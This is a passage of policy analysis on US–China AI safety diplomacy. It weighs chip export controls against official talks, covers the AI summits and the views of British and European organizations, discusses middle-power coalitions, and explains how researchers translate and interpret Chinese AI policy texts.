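American capabilities seem to have made Beijing more interested in talking. In September Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, warned that AI from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI posed "serious risks to my country's critical information infrastructure", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A person close to Chinese regulators told Olcott, Leahy and colleagues at the Financial Times that they took the essay as a sign there was room to discuss AI at the coming summit.

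People can fear a rival's models without being willing to limit their own. Another person familiar with the regulators' thinking told Olcott and colleagues that strict oversight doesn't serve China's interests while the country is still catching up. An executive at a Chinese AI company said that developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot generally assume that Americans will build human-level AI first, and that whoever does so will have to answer the ethical questions. An investor in two Chinese model developers hardly ever heard safety mentioned in investor meetings. These people spoke anonymously, but their accounts are more informative than an official statement because they depart from Beijing's picture of itself as a responsible leader in AI governance. If they are right, Chinese companies have a reason to leave safety to someone else while they are behind.

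The history of nuclear weapons is also inconclusive. Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the talks that led the United States and the Soviet Union to cap their missiles in 1972, when the Soviets had roughly caught up. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control and built its own. But in 1963 it was well behind in warheads and still signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which allowed underground tests, so the Soviet programme could continue. A country that is behind may well sign an agreement that doesn't stop it from catching up. This is encouraging for the lowest level of Amodei's plan, but not for the third.

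### Why controls might get in the way

#### Safety starts to look like containment

Beijing's official response to Amodei's essay was hostile. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China", KPBS reports.

Specialists who want cooperation objected too. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua told Olcott and colleagues that she was deeply concerned and disappointed. She said Chinese safety experts wanted to work with the United States, but the essay gave the impression that there was less room for this than they had expected. She thought treating the subject as a national security matter made cooperation harder. Her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao argued similarly that claims about distillation, which attribute Chinese models' progress to copying, create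 political pressure that obstructs technical cooperation.

These criticisms match the government's line, so it is hard to know how much of them Xiao and Sun would repeat in private. An article that Xiao published nine days before Amodei's essay is better evidence of her views. In it she admitted that Beijing had announced no clear agenda for the official dialogue. She didn't make the talks conditional on lifting the chip controls, and asked only that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions "immediately preceding a dialogue". If the controls made cooperation impossible, one would expect her to ask for much more.

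*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) describes a post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match his own skills within a year, but he sees no point in holding back while other companies carry on, and feels he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Someone who reasons like this could support joint restraint. But Liu also doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, so he probably wouldn't support a plan to preserve an American lead.

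Paul Triolo, the consultant quoted earlier, thinks Anthropic's May paper will make "technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". According to Domino Theory, he told his newsletter readers that the problem is a strategy that publicly attributes Chinese progress to theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition. Triolo would keep the controls, which he calls an important tool in *Rethinking the small yard high fence*, but with clearer definitions and thresholds that keep up with the industry. He therefore objects partly to Anthropic's language, which the company could change without giving up the policy.

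Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked a more basic question in the KPBS report. If Washington wants China's cooperation on safety while restricting its compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The answer is fairly easy for incident reports or bioweapons, since China doesn't need American chips to cooperate on either. It is much harder for a joint slowdown, where each side must believe the other isn't using the time to get ahead.

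#### Controls push Chinese companies towards the state

In *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, Charles Sun (2026) argues that chip export controls strengthen the system they are supposed to weaken. When foreign chips are scarce, Chinese companies depend more on domestic computing, which the state subsidises. This gives them more reason to follow the government's priorities and to find capabilities wherever they can, including through distillation. Distillation then leads Washington to tighten the controls, which restarts the cycle.

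One of Sun's examples is a development zone in Beijing that refunds 40% of a company's computing costs if it uses domestic chips and 30% if it doesn't. For every 100 yuan of computing, the company pays 60 yuan in the first case and 70 in the second, so a domestic supplier could charge about a sixth more and still match a foreign one's price. Many companies would presumably give up that modest advantage for much better American chips. The controls make those chips hard to get, which may help domestic suppliers more than the subsidy does.

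If Sun is right, talks suffer in two ways. Chinese developers become less independent of the government, so foreign scientists have fewer counterparts who can speak for themselves. Access to American chips also becomes a weaker bargaining tool as Chinese companies learn to do without them. Sun concedes that the cycle depends on domestic chips being good enough to build competitive models. Feith replies that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before the controls. This doesn't refute Sun, because the government may still have needed the controls to persuade its companies to pursue it.

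#### Fewer chips don't make a rival more cautious

A preprint from the Catholic University of Leuven and the Future of Life Institute models the AI race as a two-player game. The New Indian Express describes its four parameters: the gap between the players, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize. In one possible outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the other player uses the pause to catch up. According to the newspaper, this outcome disappears when the trailing player becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

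That is a good objection to using controls to change China's mind, but a weaker one to controls in general. A rival that is a year behind can't overtake during a six-month pause, whatever it thinks about catastrophe. For a longer pause, what China's leaders believe about the danger matters more than how many chips they have, but Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing data about AI incidents with Beijing.

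### What the dates show

If chip controls prevented talks, talks should stop after each new restriction. If controls helped bring about talks, talks should be more likely to follow tighter controls than looser ones.

| Date | US chip policy towards China | Official contact on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls | |
| October 2023 | Controls tightened | |
| November 2023 | | Biden and Xi agree to hold talks |
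| May 2024 | | Meeting in Geneva |
| November 2024 | | Statement on nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | New limits on memory chips and tools | |
| April 2025 | Ban on H20 sales | |
| July 2025 | H20 ban reversed | |
| January 2026 | H200 sales possible under licence | |
| May 2026 | | Trump and Xi agree to hold talks |
| September 2026 | | Dialogue and incident channel announced |
| 16 November 2026 | Tighter rules on exports and remote access | |
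| 19 November 2026 | | Shenzhen summit, with an oral understanding on military AI |

New controls don't make official contact impossible. A month after controls were tightened in October 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks, and Trump and Xi met three days after the November 2026 rule. Relaxing controls doesn't quickly lead to talks either. Ten months passed between the reversal of the H20 ban and the next agreement to talk, and Olcott and colleagues found that this agreement had not led to any official session as of mid-September.

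The agreement of May 2026 came four months after Washington loosened the rules on H200s, which fits the idea that concessions help, but it also came when American models were well ahead, which fits Bessent's idea. The dates alone can't settle which is right. Both governments may also have had another reason. In 2025 Beijing promised to keep exporting rare earths, which American industry needs, in return for lower tariffs. NDTV suggests that the Trump administration held back from harsher measures against smuggling and distillation to protect that truce. The wish for a successful summit could therefore have produced both the milder controls and the talks.

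There is also nothing to compare the sequence with, because every official US–China meeting devoted to AI has taken place under chip controls. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra says people should judge the controls by asking where China would be without them. One would also have to ask where the talks would be without them, and a list of about a dozen events isn't enough to answer that.

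Accounts of the meetings themselves are better evidence, and they slightly favour the critics of controls. Singer says the Geneva meeting failed because Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. In July 2026 an American commerce official used a meeting with China's internet regulator to complain about distillation, and Olcott and colleagues report that the Chinese side rejected the accusation. In both cases the dispute over technology took up time that the two sides could have spent on safety.

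Beijing doesn't appear to have cancelled an AI meeting because of a chip rule, though it is willing to cancel talks and say why. In July 2024, it suspended nuclear arms control talks and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

The rule of 16 November 2026 nearly tested Xiao's request for no new restrictions just before a dialogue. The summit went ahead, but it is still unclear whether the separate AI dialogue did. If Chinese officials postponed the dialogue and cited the rule, that would be the clearest evidence so far that controls obstruct talks. If they met as planned, Xiao's condition mattered less than it seemed to.

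### Trading chips for safety commitments

Some people would make the chip controls negotiable. Mallaby calls the controls "an act of aggression" and thinks Washington should consider loosening them in return for a safety pact, Domino Theory reports. He argues that they failed to keep China from building powerful AI, so the United States would give up less than it thinks. McGuire suspects that Beijing sees America's wish for talks as a chance to win this kind of concession and close the gap with the United States.

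*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), proposes using chip controls as a threat. Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore argue that Washington should be prepared to throttle China's AI development if China won't agree to slow down, and to offer relief if it will.

Chip controls may gain time even if they stay in place whatever China does, but they can win a concession only if conceding would get them relaxed. The organizations that want both controls and talks haven't said what agreement would be enough. Anthropic writes that a large lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, but its May paper doesn't name any agreement for which Washington should relax the controls. McGuire's plan doesn't either.

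It is also unclear which chips China would accept in exchange for a safety agreement. Beijing has mostly refused the H200s it could already buy, so offering more would do little to persuade it. Chinese companies that are short of chips may want them, but Beijing would be the one to sign the agreement. It would probably care more about the machines that make advanced chips, which supporters of controls would be least willing to sell.

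Any such trade is riskier for Washington because it can't take chips back once it has delivered them, whereas China could break a safety commitment a year later. The two sides could reduce this risk by exchanging small amounts of access for small steps that each could check, such as a first set of incident reports. Renting chips would be safer for Washington than selling them, because an American cloud company can cut off a customer in a day, but that would also make renting less attractive to Beijing.

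## British and continental European organizations

European governments have few AI chips to trade for a Chinese safety commitment, but the Netherlands controls exports of ASML's chipmaking machines. It has never let the company sell its most advanced machines to China, and since 2023 it has required licences for some older ones. Both restrictions were partly a response to American pressure. A European organization that wanted tighter limits on China's compute would therefore mostly be asking its government for the same things the US government already does.

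European governments also can't slow frontier AI development by themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can influence how companies deploy their models, for example through its market or its rules. Most of Europe fits this definition. Britain is a less clear case because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its owner is American.

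British researchers work with Chinese researchers more than British diplomacy might suggest. The British Council found that 24% of the UK's AI research collaborations were with China, up from 18% in 2018, according to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of UK’s AI research collaborations done with China* (2025). But *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that Britain and Germany integrate with American AI research and not with Chinese research. Both findings could be right, because China publishes so much that 24% may be less than its expected share of British collaborations.

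### The dispute over inviting China to Bletchley

Britain at first suggested that only "like-minded" governments would attend its November 2023 AI summit. Air Street Press, a technology investor's newsletter, relayed reports that the European Union, the United States and Japan objected when Britain decided to invite China. In September the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed the invitation and said Britain couldn't protect the public from AI while excluding one of the leading AI nations, HuffPost UK reported.

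The loudest objections to inviting China to the AI summit came from Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's own party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation and wrote that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed", according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. She also pointed out that the government had ordered Huawei's equipment out of Britain's 5G networks, as *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* reports. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, thought engagement made Britain look weak.

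The newsletter Air Street Press was more worried about China helping to write international AI rules than about China breaking them. China's rules for generative AI forbid content that threatens the political order, so Chinese officials and Western scientists could both ask for "safe" AI and want different things. China had also tried to move decisions about internet standards to a UN agency where only governments negotiate. According to the newsletter, China made company delegates there take their phones into the voting booth to prove that they had voted as instructed. The newsletter wanted democracies to first agree among themselves on what to govern, which they hadn't yet done.

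Supporters of the invitation included Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the House of Commons defence committee, and several researchers at a workshop held by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organization. Garfinkel and Heim gave the workshop's reasons in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* The summit might be the only chance to include China, since the G7 and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, would leave it out by default. China would also be more willing to adopt rules it had helped to create, and its AI policy, still flexible at the time, might not stay that way. One attendee disagreed, because other governments might be less keen to come and some subjects would be harder to discuss with Chinese officials present.

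This was partly a disagreement about the summit's purpose. Air Street's warning applies if governments meet to write standards, but China has much less to subvert if they are only asked to acknowledge a danger.

#### What China signed

China, 27 other countries and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns. They promised to study the risks together and to build "respective risk-based policies", while accepting that each country's approach might differ. The declaration doesn't require anyone to test a model or stop developing one.

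The firmer commitments came on the summit's second day, when Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced that "like-minded governments" and AI companies would work together to test new models before release. Ten countries, not including China, signed the agreement, according to Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*. China's Ministry of Science and Technology said afterwards that its vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, attended that day. But The Japan Times (2023) reported that Britain had left China off the list of participants and that Wu did not appear in the group photograph.

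So Britain separated the two purposes. China took part in identifying the risks, and a smaller group handled testing. This addressed much of Air Street's objection, and also the worry at the GovAI workshop about frank discussion.

Sunak said that those who opposed inviting China, and those who thought it would never agree to anything, "were wrong". China's signature proves the second group wrong, but it can't refute Truss, because the declaration contains almost nothing that a government could clearly break.

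### Later summits and the safety institutes

| Summit | Chinese presence | Who backed the joint text |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Vice-minister | China, the United States and Britain |
| Seoul, May 2024 | At the ministers' meeting | The United States and Britain, but not China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Vice-premier | China, but not the United States or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Almost none | China and the United States |

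If the GovAI workshop is right that China adopts frameworks it has helped to create, China should have signed again in Seoul. It attended but did not join the ministers' agreement to work out what counts as a "severe risk" from an AI system, such as a model that evades human oversight, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). That counts somewhat against the workshop's argument. But the organizers had invited China only to the ministers' session, as CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* notes, so China contributed less to the Seoul texts than the argument assumes.

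France worked harder to involve China in its AI Action Summit. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, reports that Presidents Macron and Xi issued a joint declaration on AI governance in May 2024 and that the summit's organizers visited Beijing that November. China sent Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing to Paris and backed the final statement. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and Vice-President Vance warned there against excessive regulation, DW (2025) reported. Britain said it refused because the text did too little about national security, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable*. A European host can apparently do much to secure Beijing's signature, but it may lose Washington's for reasons that have little to do with China.

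TIME found China "all but absent" from the New Delhi AI summit. China still endorsed the summit's declaration, as did the United States, but the text contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). A country can evidently sign without taking much part, so signatures are a poor measure of engagement. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027.

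Like Bletchley's second day, the network of AI safety institutes, the government offices that test advanced models, excluded China. Its ten founding members were the United States, Britain, the EU, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. China later announced a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at the Paris summit. In its history of the association, the Carnegie Endowment mentions that senior Chinese figures attended Bletchley. This suggests that the invitation may have helped the people in China who take AI risks seriously, although their interest began several years earlier.

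RAND's warning about hacking tests is a reason to keep China out of joint testing, but checking any agreement that includes China would require Chinese counterparts who use comparable tests. Staff at the British institute and Chinese scientists contributed to the Singapore Consensus, which gives them some contact without shared access to models.

### Where the British organizations stand

**Centre for the Governance of AI.** GovAI has taken no institutional position on China in its posts about the summits, and a note on the posts says they represent only their authors' views. Those authors have fairly consistently wanted China included. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues wrote that the summits were the only AI forum outside the UN where China considered itself a founding member. They hoped more Chinese companies would sign the safety commitments made in Seoul. Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the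 only Chinese signatory at the time. Two other GovAI researchers helped write Siddiqui and colleagues' study of promising US–China topics.

Garfinkel and Heim thought in 2023 that chip export controls would "probably only delay" China's ability to build high-risk models. Heim later argued at RAND for reinforcing the controls. The two positions are compatible because a delay is more useful if governments use it to reach an agreement, though Heim's RAND essay gives other reasons for reinforcing the controls.

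**Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.** The initiative's China group supports talks with China. It studies Chinese AI policy and wants its work to support "official and unofficial dialogues with Chinese actors", according to the initiative's *China AI Governance*. The group's description of its work mentions chip controls as a sign of growing competition but makes no recommendation about them.

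Its co-director Robert Trager, who was also GovAI's lead on international governance, went further in a personal capacity. He doubted that export restrictions would be enough and argued that rivals can cooperate without becoming friends, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, contrasted this with the view of Bill Drexel of CNAS, who said American diplomats had tried to separate climate and space debris from the wider rivalry, but China had used them as bargaining tools.

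Trager's example supports a narrower kind of cooperation than a joint slowdown. The treaty mainly stopped other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the superpowers kept their own. An AI equivalent might keep dangerous models from terrorists and smaller states while the United States and China went on racing. European countries would probably be among those giving something up.

The **Oxford China Policy Lab** is closer to a China-watching group than to a campaign. Its co-founder and director, Kayla Blomquist, worked as an American diplomat in China and later held a fellowship at GovAI, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. Zilan Qian, who has been a fellow at the lab, objected to calling chip controls "AI safety", but her objection is not evidence of the lab's position.

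**Cambridge's risk centres.** The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence have long worked with Chinese academics. In 2020 their researchers published a paper with Yi Zeng and another Beijing scholar on cross-cultural cooperation in AI ethics. They argued that mistrust often comes from misunderstanding, and that countries can agree on practical rules without agreeing on the values behind them. They suggested more translation and student exchanges, and conferences that alternate between continents. The paper predates the chip controls, so it is weak evidence of either centre's view of them. Its lead author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has since criticised the narrative of a US–China race.

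**Centre for Long-Term Resilience.** This London think tank advises the British government on extreme risks, and China is not a main subject of the AI work it is known for. In 2024 it recommended that Britain set up a system for reporting AI incidents. Though domestic, the system would provide the reporting by companies that Triolo thinks an international incident channel needs.

London is also home to ControlAI, which wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. The research organizations all support contact with China, and none campaigns for tighter chip controls in the work described here. This may reflect their practical options rather than softness toward China, since British researchers have little influence over who gets Nvidia's chips, while their government has already invited a Chinese minister.

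### Where the continental organizations stand

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) in Paris and The Future Society, which works from Brussels among other places, have the clearest position on China because they run the call for AI red lines. They want negotiated limits that would also bind China. The call takes no position on chip controls.

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva works with diplomats on AI governance at the UN, where China has a full voice and its inclusion is not in dispute. Dennis and colleagues, writing for GovAI, are sceptical of this route because they think the UN is good at dialogue and general norms but badly suited to detailed technical agreements between major powers. The Simon Institute's approach looks stronger if the first need is a process that China accepts as legitimate than if it is a testing standard that two governments could adopt next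 year.

SaferAI in Paris is best known for rating how well AI companies manage risk and for helping to develop European standards. This work involves neither of the two questions about China. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market, so a Chinese company would face the same duties as an American one. SaferAI can therefore affect Chinese developers without having a China policy, but only those that want European customers, as some do. Geopolitechs's account of an Oxford seminar on cooperation between Europe and China describes Chinese AI companies looking abroad for growth at a time when politics has made the American market riskier.

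Europe relies more on specialists such as MERICS in Berlin than on these safety groups for detailed knowledge of what those companies and their regulators are doing.

### Could middle powers bring about an agreement?

If the United States and China each wait for the other to act, countries outside the race might prompt them to act. Some proposals would have these countries serve as brokers, helping the two governments understand each other and finding terms both can accept. Under others, these countries would commit to limits first and then press the United States and China to join.

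#### Brokering

Before the Bletchley summit, Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) raised the possibility that Britain could act as a mediator, but noted that others expected Britain to align more closely with the United States. Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) makes a more general case for "technological swing states", which have both technical capacity and freedom to manoeuvre. Tran argues that these states can use uncertainty about how AI systems work to their advantage, by keeping their options open and retaining the trust of both sides while they bring rival rules closer together.

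Ambiguity helps a country stay on good terms with two rivals, but it is less useful once they want to verify each other's promises, because an inspector has to say plainly what happened in a data centre. Britain also has more of Tran's first quality than of the second, and it joined the United States in refusing to sign in Paris, which can't have helped. Switzerland and Singapore are more plausible brokers. Swiss President Guy Parmelin has urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few powers don't control AI governance, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*.

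Trump and Xi agreed on their dialogue and incident channel in meetings with each other in 2026, which suggests that a broker isn't always necessary. A third country might still help with the details by hosting technical talks or by proposing a definition of an incident, so that neither side has to accept its rival's.

#### Committing first

Some campaigners against superintelligence propose a coalition that would start with other countries and bring in the superpowers later, reversing the order of MIRI's draft agreement, which starts with the United States and China. The coalition would come into force once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Members would accept strict limits on their own AI development, stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders, and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services. If an outsider continued with dangerous research,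 members would impose sanctions and eventually isolate it economically. Staying out would become more expensive as more countries joined, until one superpower joined and left the other on its own.

The EU and India could meet both thresholds by themselves, with roughly 21% of world GDP and 23% of world population. Without India, the population threshold would be much harder to meet, because the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have only about 9% of the world's people and would need several large developing countries to join them. India did not join the Finnish and Norwegian declaration at its launch in September 2026, though its demands are far smaller.

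#### The objection that they lack leverage

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that middle powers can't match the United States or China across the whole range of AI technology, and recommends that they build enough capacity to keep a choice between the two. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that middle powers matter a great deal for how AI affects people's lives. That may be true, but they could influence how companies deploy AI without influencing whether those companies build superintelligence.

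Their best lever is the supply chain, which depends on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. It has several weaknesses:

- **It works slowly.** If the Netherlands stopped exporting tomorrow, the chips already in data centres would keep running and factories would keep using the machines they have. The campaigners concede that timing is critical, and that even economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach.
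- **It works unevenly.** China already can't buy ASML's best machines, so the Netherlands has mainly older models and maintenance left to withhold from it. The factories that supply American companies still depend on the best ones.
- **The United States can push back.** ASML builds the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego. Washington could also press coalition members one at a time, offering each a reason to leave. Heavy penalties for leaving might hold the group together, but they would also make governments more reluctant to join.

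*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that allies with resources America needs could use them to bargain for a place in an American-led AI project. It accepts that withholding those resources would slow the project relative to China. This may be the most serious problem with the approach. The paper also notes that America's East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence against China. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are therefore unlikely to withhold resources, their strongest form of leverage, unless they have good reason to think that China will stop too, which is what the coalition is meant to bring about.

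Countries with leverage also have to decide what to use it for. A post from Forethought, a research group in Oxford, argues that America needs the help of countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to beat China, and advises them to ask for guarantees in return. A coalition to stop both superpowers would have the opposite aim but rely on much the same machines and factories. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026), written at Cambridge's Bennett School, instead favours small groups of countries with complementary strengths. Such groups could make their members less dependent on either superpower without bringing the two superpowers any closer to an agreement.

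A smaller commitment would avoid most of these problems. A few European governments could open some of their own data centres to foreign inspectors, including Chinese and American ones, and publish how well the inspections detected a forbidden training run. This would require no leverage over anyone and put no pressure on Washington or Beijing, but it would give both governments a tested procedure, which they currently lack.

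## Research groups that study Chinese AI

Most people who argue about questions of Chinese politics, such as whether Chinese officials would send inspectors to a European data centre, can't read the relevant documents in Chinese. They depend on a small number of researchers who translate and interpret them. Organizations that disagree about chips and treaties therefore often work from the same evidence, and an error in it can mislead both sides.

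These researchers also rely heavily on one another. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) looks for Chinese institutions that resemble the American and British AI safety institutes. It starts from Concordia AI's reports, a series by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, and a chapter by the legal scholar Angela Zhang, all in English, and also cites CSET's translations. Elmgren and Guest then worked with a Carnegie researcher on *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network that represents China abroad on AI safety. That study cites Sheehan and CSET again, along with *Chinese AISI Counterparts*.

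So agreement among these publications is weaker evidence than it might seem. Elmgren and Guest reduced this problem by running their own searches in Mandarin on two search engines and on Chinese government websites.

### Who produces the evidence

| Producer | Type | Main product |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Washington research centre | Full translations of Chinese rules, plans and standards |
| Carnegie Endowment | Washington think tank | Studies of how Chinese AI policy is made |
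| Concordia AI | Beijing social enterprise | Reports and databases on AI safety in China |
| MERICS | Berlin think tank | Analysis of Chinese policy and technology for European readers |
| Center for China Analysis | Part of the Asia Society, New York | Analysis of Chinese politics, economics and technology |
| Trivium China | Consultancy | Policy monitoring for companies and investors |
| ChinaTalk | Newsletter and podcast | Translations, interviews and commentary |
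| ChinAI | Newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding | Translations of Chinese writing on AI |

CSET's translations are most useful when an argument depends on exact wording. They include China's 2021 ethical norms for AI, under which developers should keep humans in control of AI, and a 2024 standard for testing generative AI. CSET also gives policy advice, but people who reject it can still use the translations.

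Carnegie's Sheehan has described a "world of ideas" that shapes Chinese policy before officials write it down. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* uses this idea to justify studying scientists' statements as clues to what the government might do. Concordia, which also convenes talks, tracks Chinese scientists' research. Its spring 2024 report counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety a month and found that 11 groups wrote a large share of them.

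Trivium's clients want to know how a new rule will affect their business, so catastrophic risk matters less to them than licences and subsidies. ChinaTalk has a broader audience and has published material useful to several camps. It ran Lennart Heim's essay on America's compute advantage and interviewed Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra, but also published the analysis suggesting that American regulation might not need China's agreement.

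### From a Chinese text to an English finding

#### Choosing what to translate

In January 2026, leading figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke at a conference in Beijing. A Chinese technology influencer posted a 40-page transcript, which ChinaTalk cut by half and translated as *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. In it, Yao Shunyu of Tencent says that lithography machines could become a bottleneck for China, but that a shortage of people willing to take risks on new methods may matter more. An advocate of export controls could easily quote the first remark as evidence that the controls work and leave out the second.

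Individual translators make a wider range of Chinese texts available. *2026: Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy* (Cowhig, 2026) links to other recent posts on Cowhig's translation blog, including posts on using AI against corruption, AI and national security, and how young scholars think AI affects art and relationships, and one on preventing an AI "doomsday". Someone who reads only translations about doomsday will overestimate how much Chinese writing on AI is about it.

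#### Translating key terms

The Chinese word *ānquán* (安全) means both safety and security. An official who calls for AI *ānquán* might want to keep a model under human control, protect it from hackers, or stop it from criticising the Party. Elmgren and Guest cite Sheehan's finding that the Party's calls to keep AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" have mostly referred to national security and the state's control over AI. Another term, *tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*, can mean either general-purpose AI, which already exists, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually implies something much more capable.

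A translator often has to look at what an institution does to work out what it means by "safety". The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence runs a testing platform called FlagEval with a category for "safety and values". Some of its tests check whether a model slanders the Communist Party or harms the national image. Others check whether it helps with cyberattacks or reveals private information, which Western safety institutes would also recognise as risks. Neither "safety" in the Western sense nor "censorship" describes the whole category. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns more generally that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally.

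Yi Zeng, who signed the red-lines call, appears as Zeng Yi in many Chinese sources, which put the family name first.

#### Judging a text's authority

In July 2024 the Party's leaders resolved to establish a system for supervising AI safety. Singer and colleagues call this the most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to then, but the decision didn't specify which risks the system should cover. The official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province, who couldn't set national policy, wrote much more clearly about advanced AI than the Party's leaders had. His article in the *People's Daily* called for research on "frontier safety technology".

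Chinese technical standards show a similar pattern. In February 2024 the standards committee TC260 encouraged companies to consider long-term risks such as deception and self-improvement, but did not explain how to test for them. The first draft of a more authoritative national standard, published three months later, left those risks out.

Analysts also check whether official wording is new. In July 2026 Xi called for early-warning and emergency systems for AI, and MIRI counts that speech as a promising sign. But the official account of an April 2025 Politburo session on AI already included a proposal for risk-warning and emergency-response systems. The repetition suggests that the idea has become established policy and that the 2026 speech was less new than it seems on its own.

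#### Interviewing

Singer and colleagues reviewed hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents and conducted dozens of interviews. Interviews help with events that leave few official records. In late 2024, for example, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become China's AI safety institute, but the government announced nothing.

Chinese experts who talk to foreign researchers are probably more internationally minded than their colleagues. They may overestimate the influence of people like themselves, or have reason to exaggerate it. Official documents don't have this bias, but they rarely show who disagreed.

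### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") published an article warning of *zhìnéng bàofā* (智能爆发), which the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) translates as "intelligence explosion". According to the article, AI could develop goals during such an explosion that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival.

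In English, "intelligence explosion" usually refers to the theory that recursive self-improvement will continue until an AI system far exceeds human abilities. The Chinese phrase is less precise. It uses *bàofā*, which can describe a volcanic eruption or an outbreak of disease, rather than *bàozhà*, the usual word for a bomb exploding. Some Chinese readers understand the phrase as "intelligence burst", which could mean only very rapid progress. Translating it as "explosion" may therefore attribute to *Qiushi* a theory of self-improvement that its readers wouldn't necessarily find there. The warning about human survival is the same in either translation.

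Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. It is unusual because the most authoritative Chinese texts have tended to be the vaguest about such risks. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview in which Yi Zeng argued for putting safety first, under a headline ending "Better slow than sorry". It also carried a notice that the views weren't necessarily those of the newspaper. The interview favoured caution more strongly than the *Qiushi* article did, but it was much weaker evidence of what the Party thinks.

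A more cautious reading is that the article expresses the journal's own view and doesn't signal a change in policy. Treaty campaigners can accurately quote its warning about human survival, and control advocates can accurately point out that it contains no call to slow or stop AI development. Hearing only one of these points would give someone the wrong impression of the article.

jacquesthibs uses the article for a third purpose, to compare the Party's language with that of Chinese companies. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". If "explosion" is the right translation, a Party journal was warning about a process that Chinese companies openly hope to start. From this and other evidence, jacquesthibs gets the impression that the companies take AGI seriously but don't yet think much about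 superintelligence. That would help explain why they can be enthusiastic about self-improvement without sharing the journal's fear, though it is only an impression.

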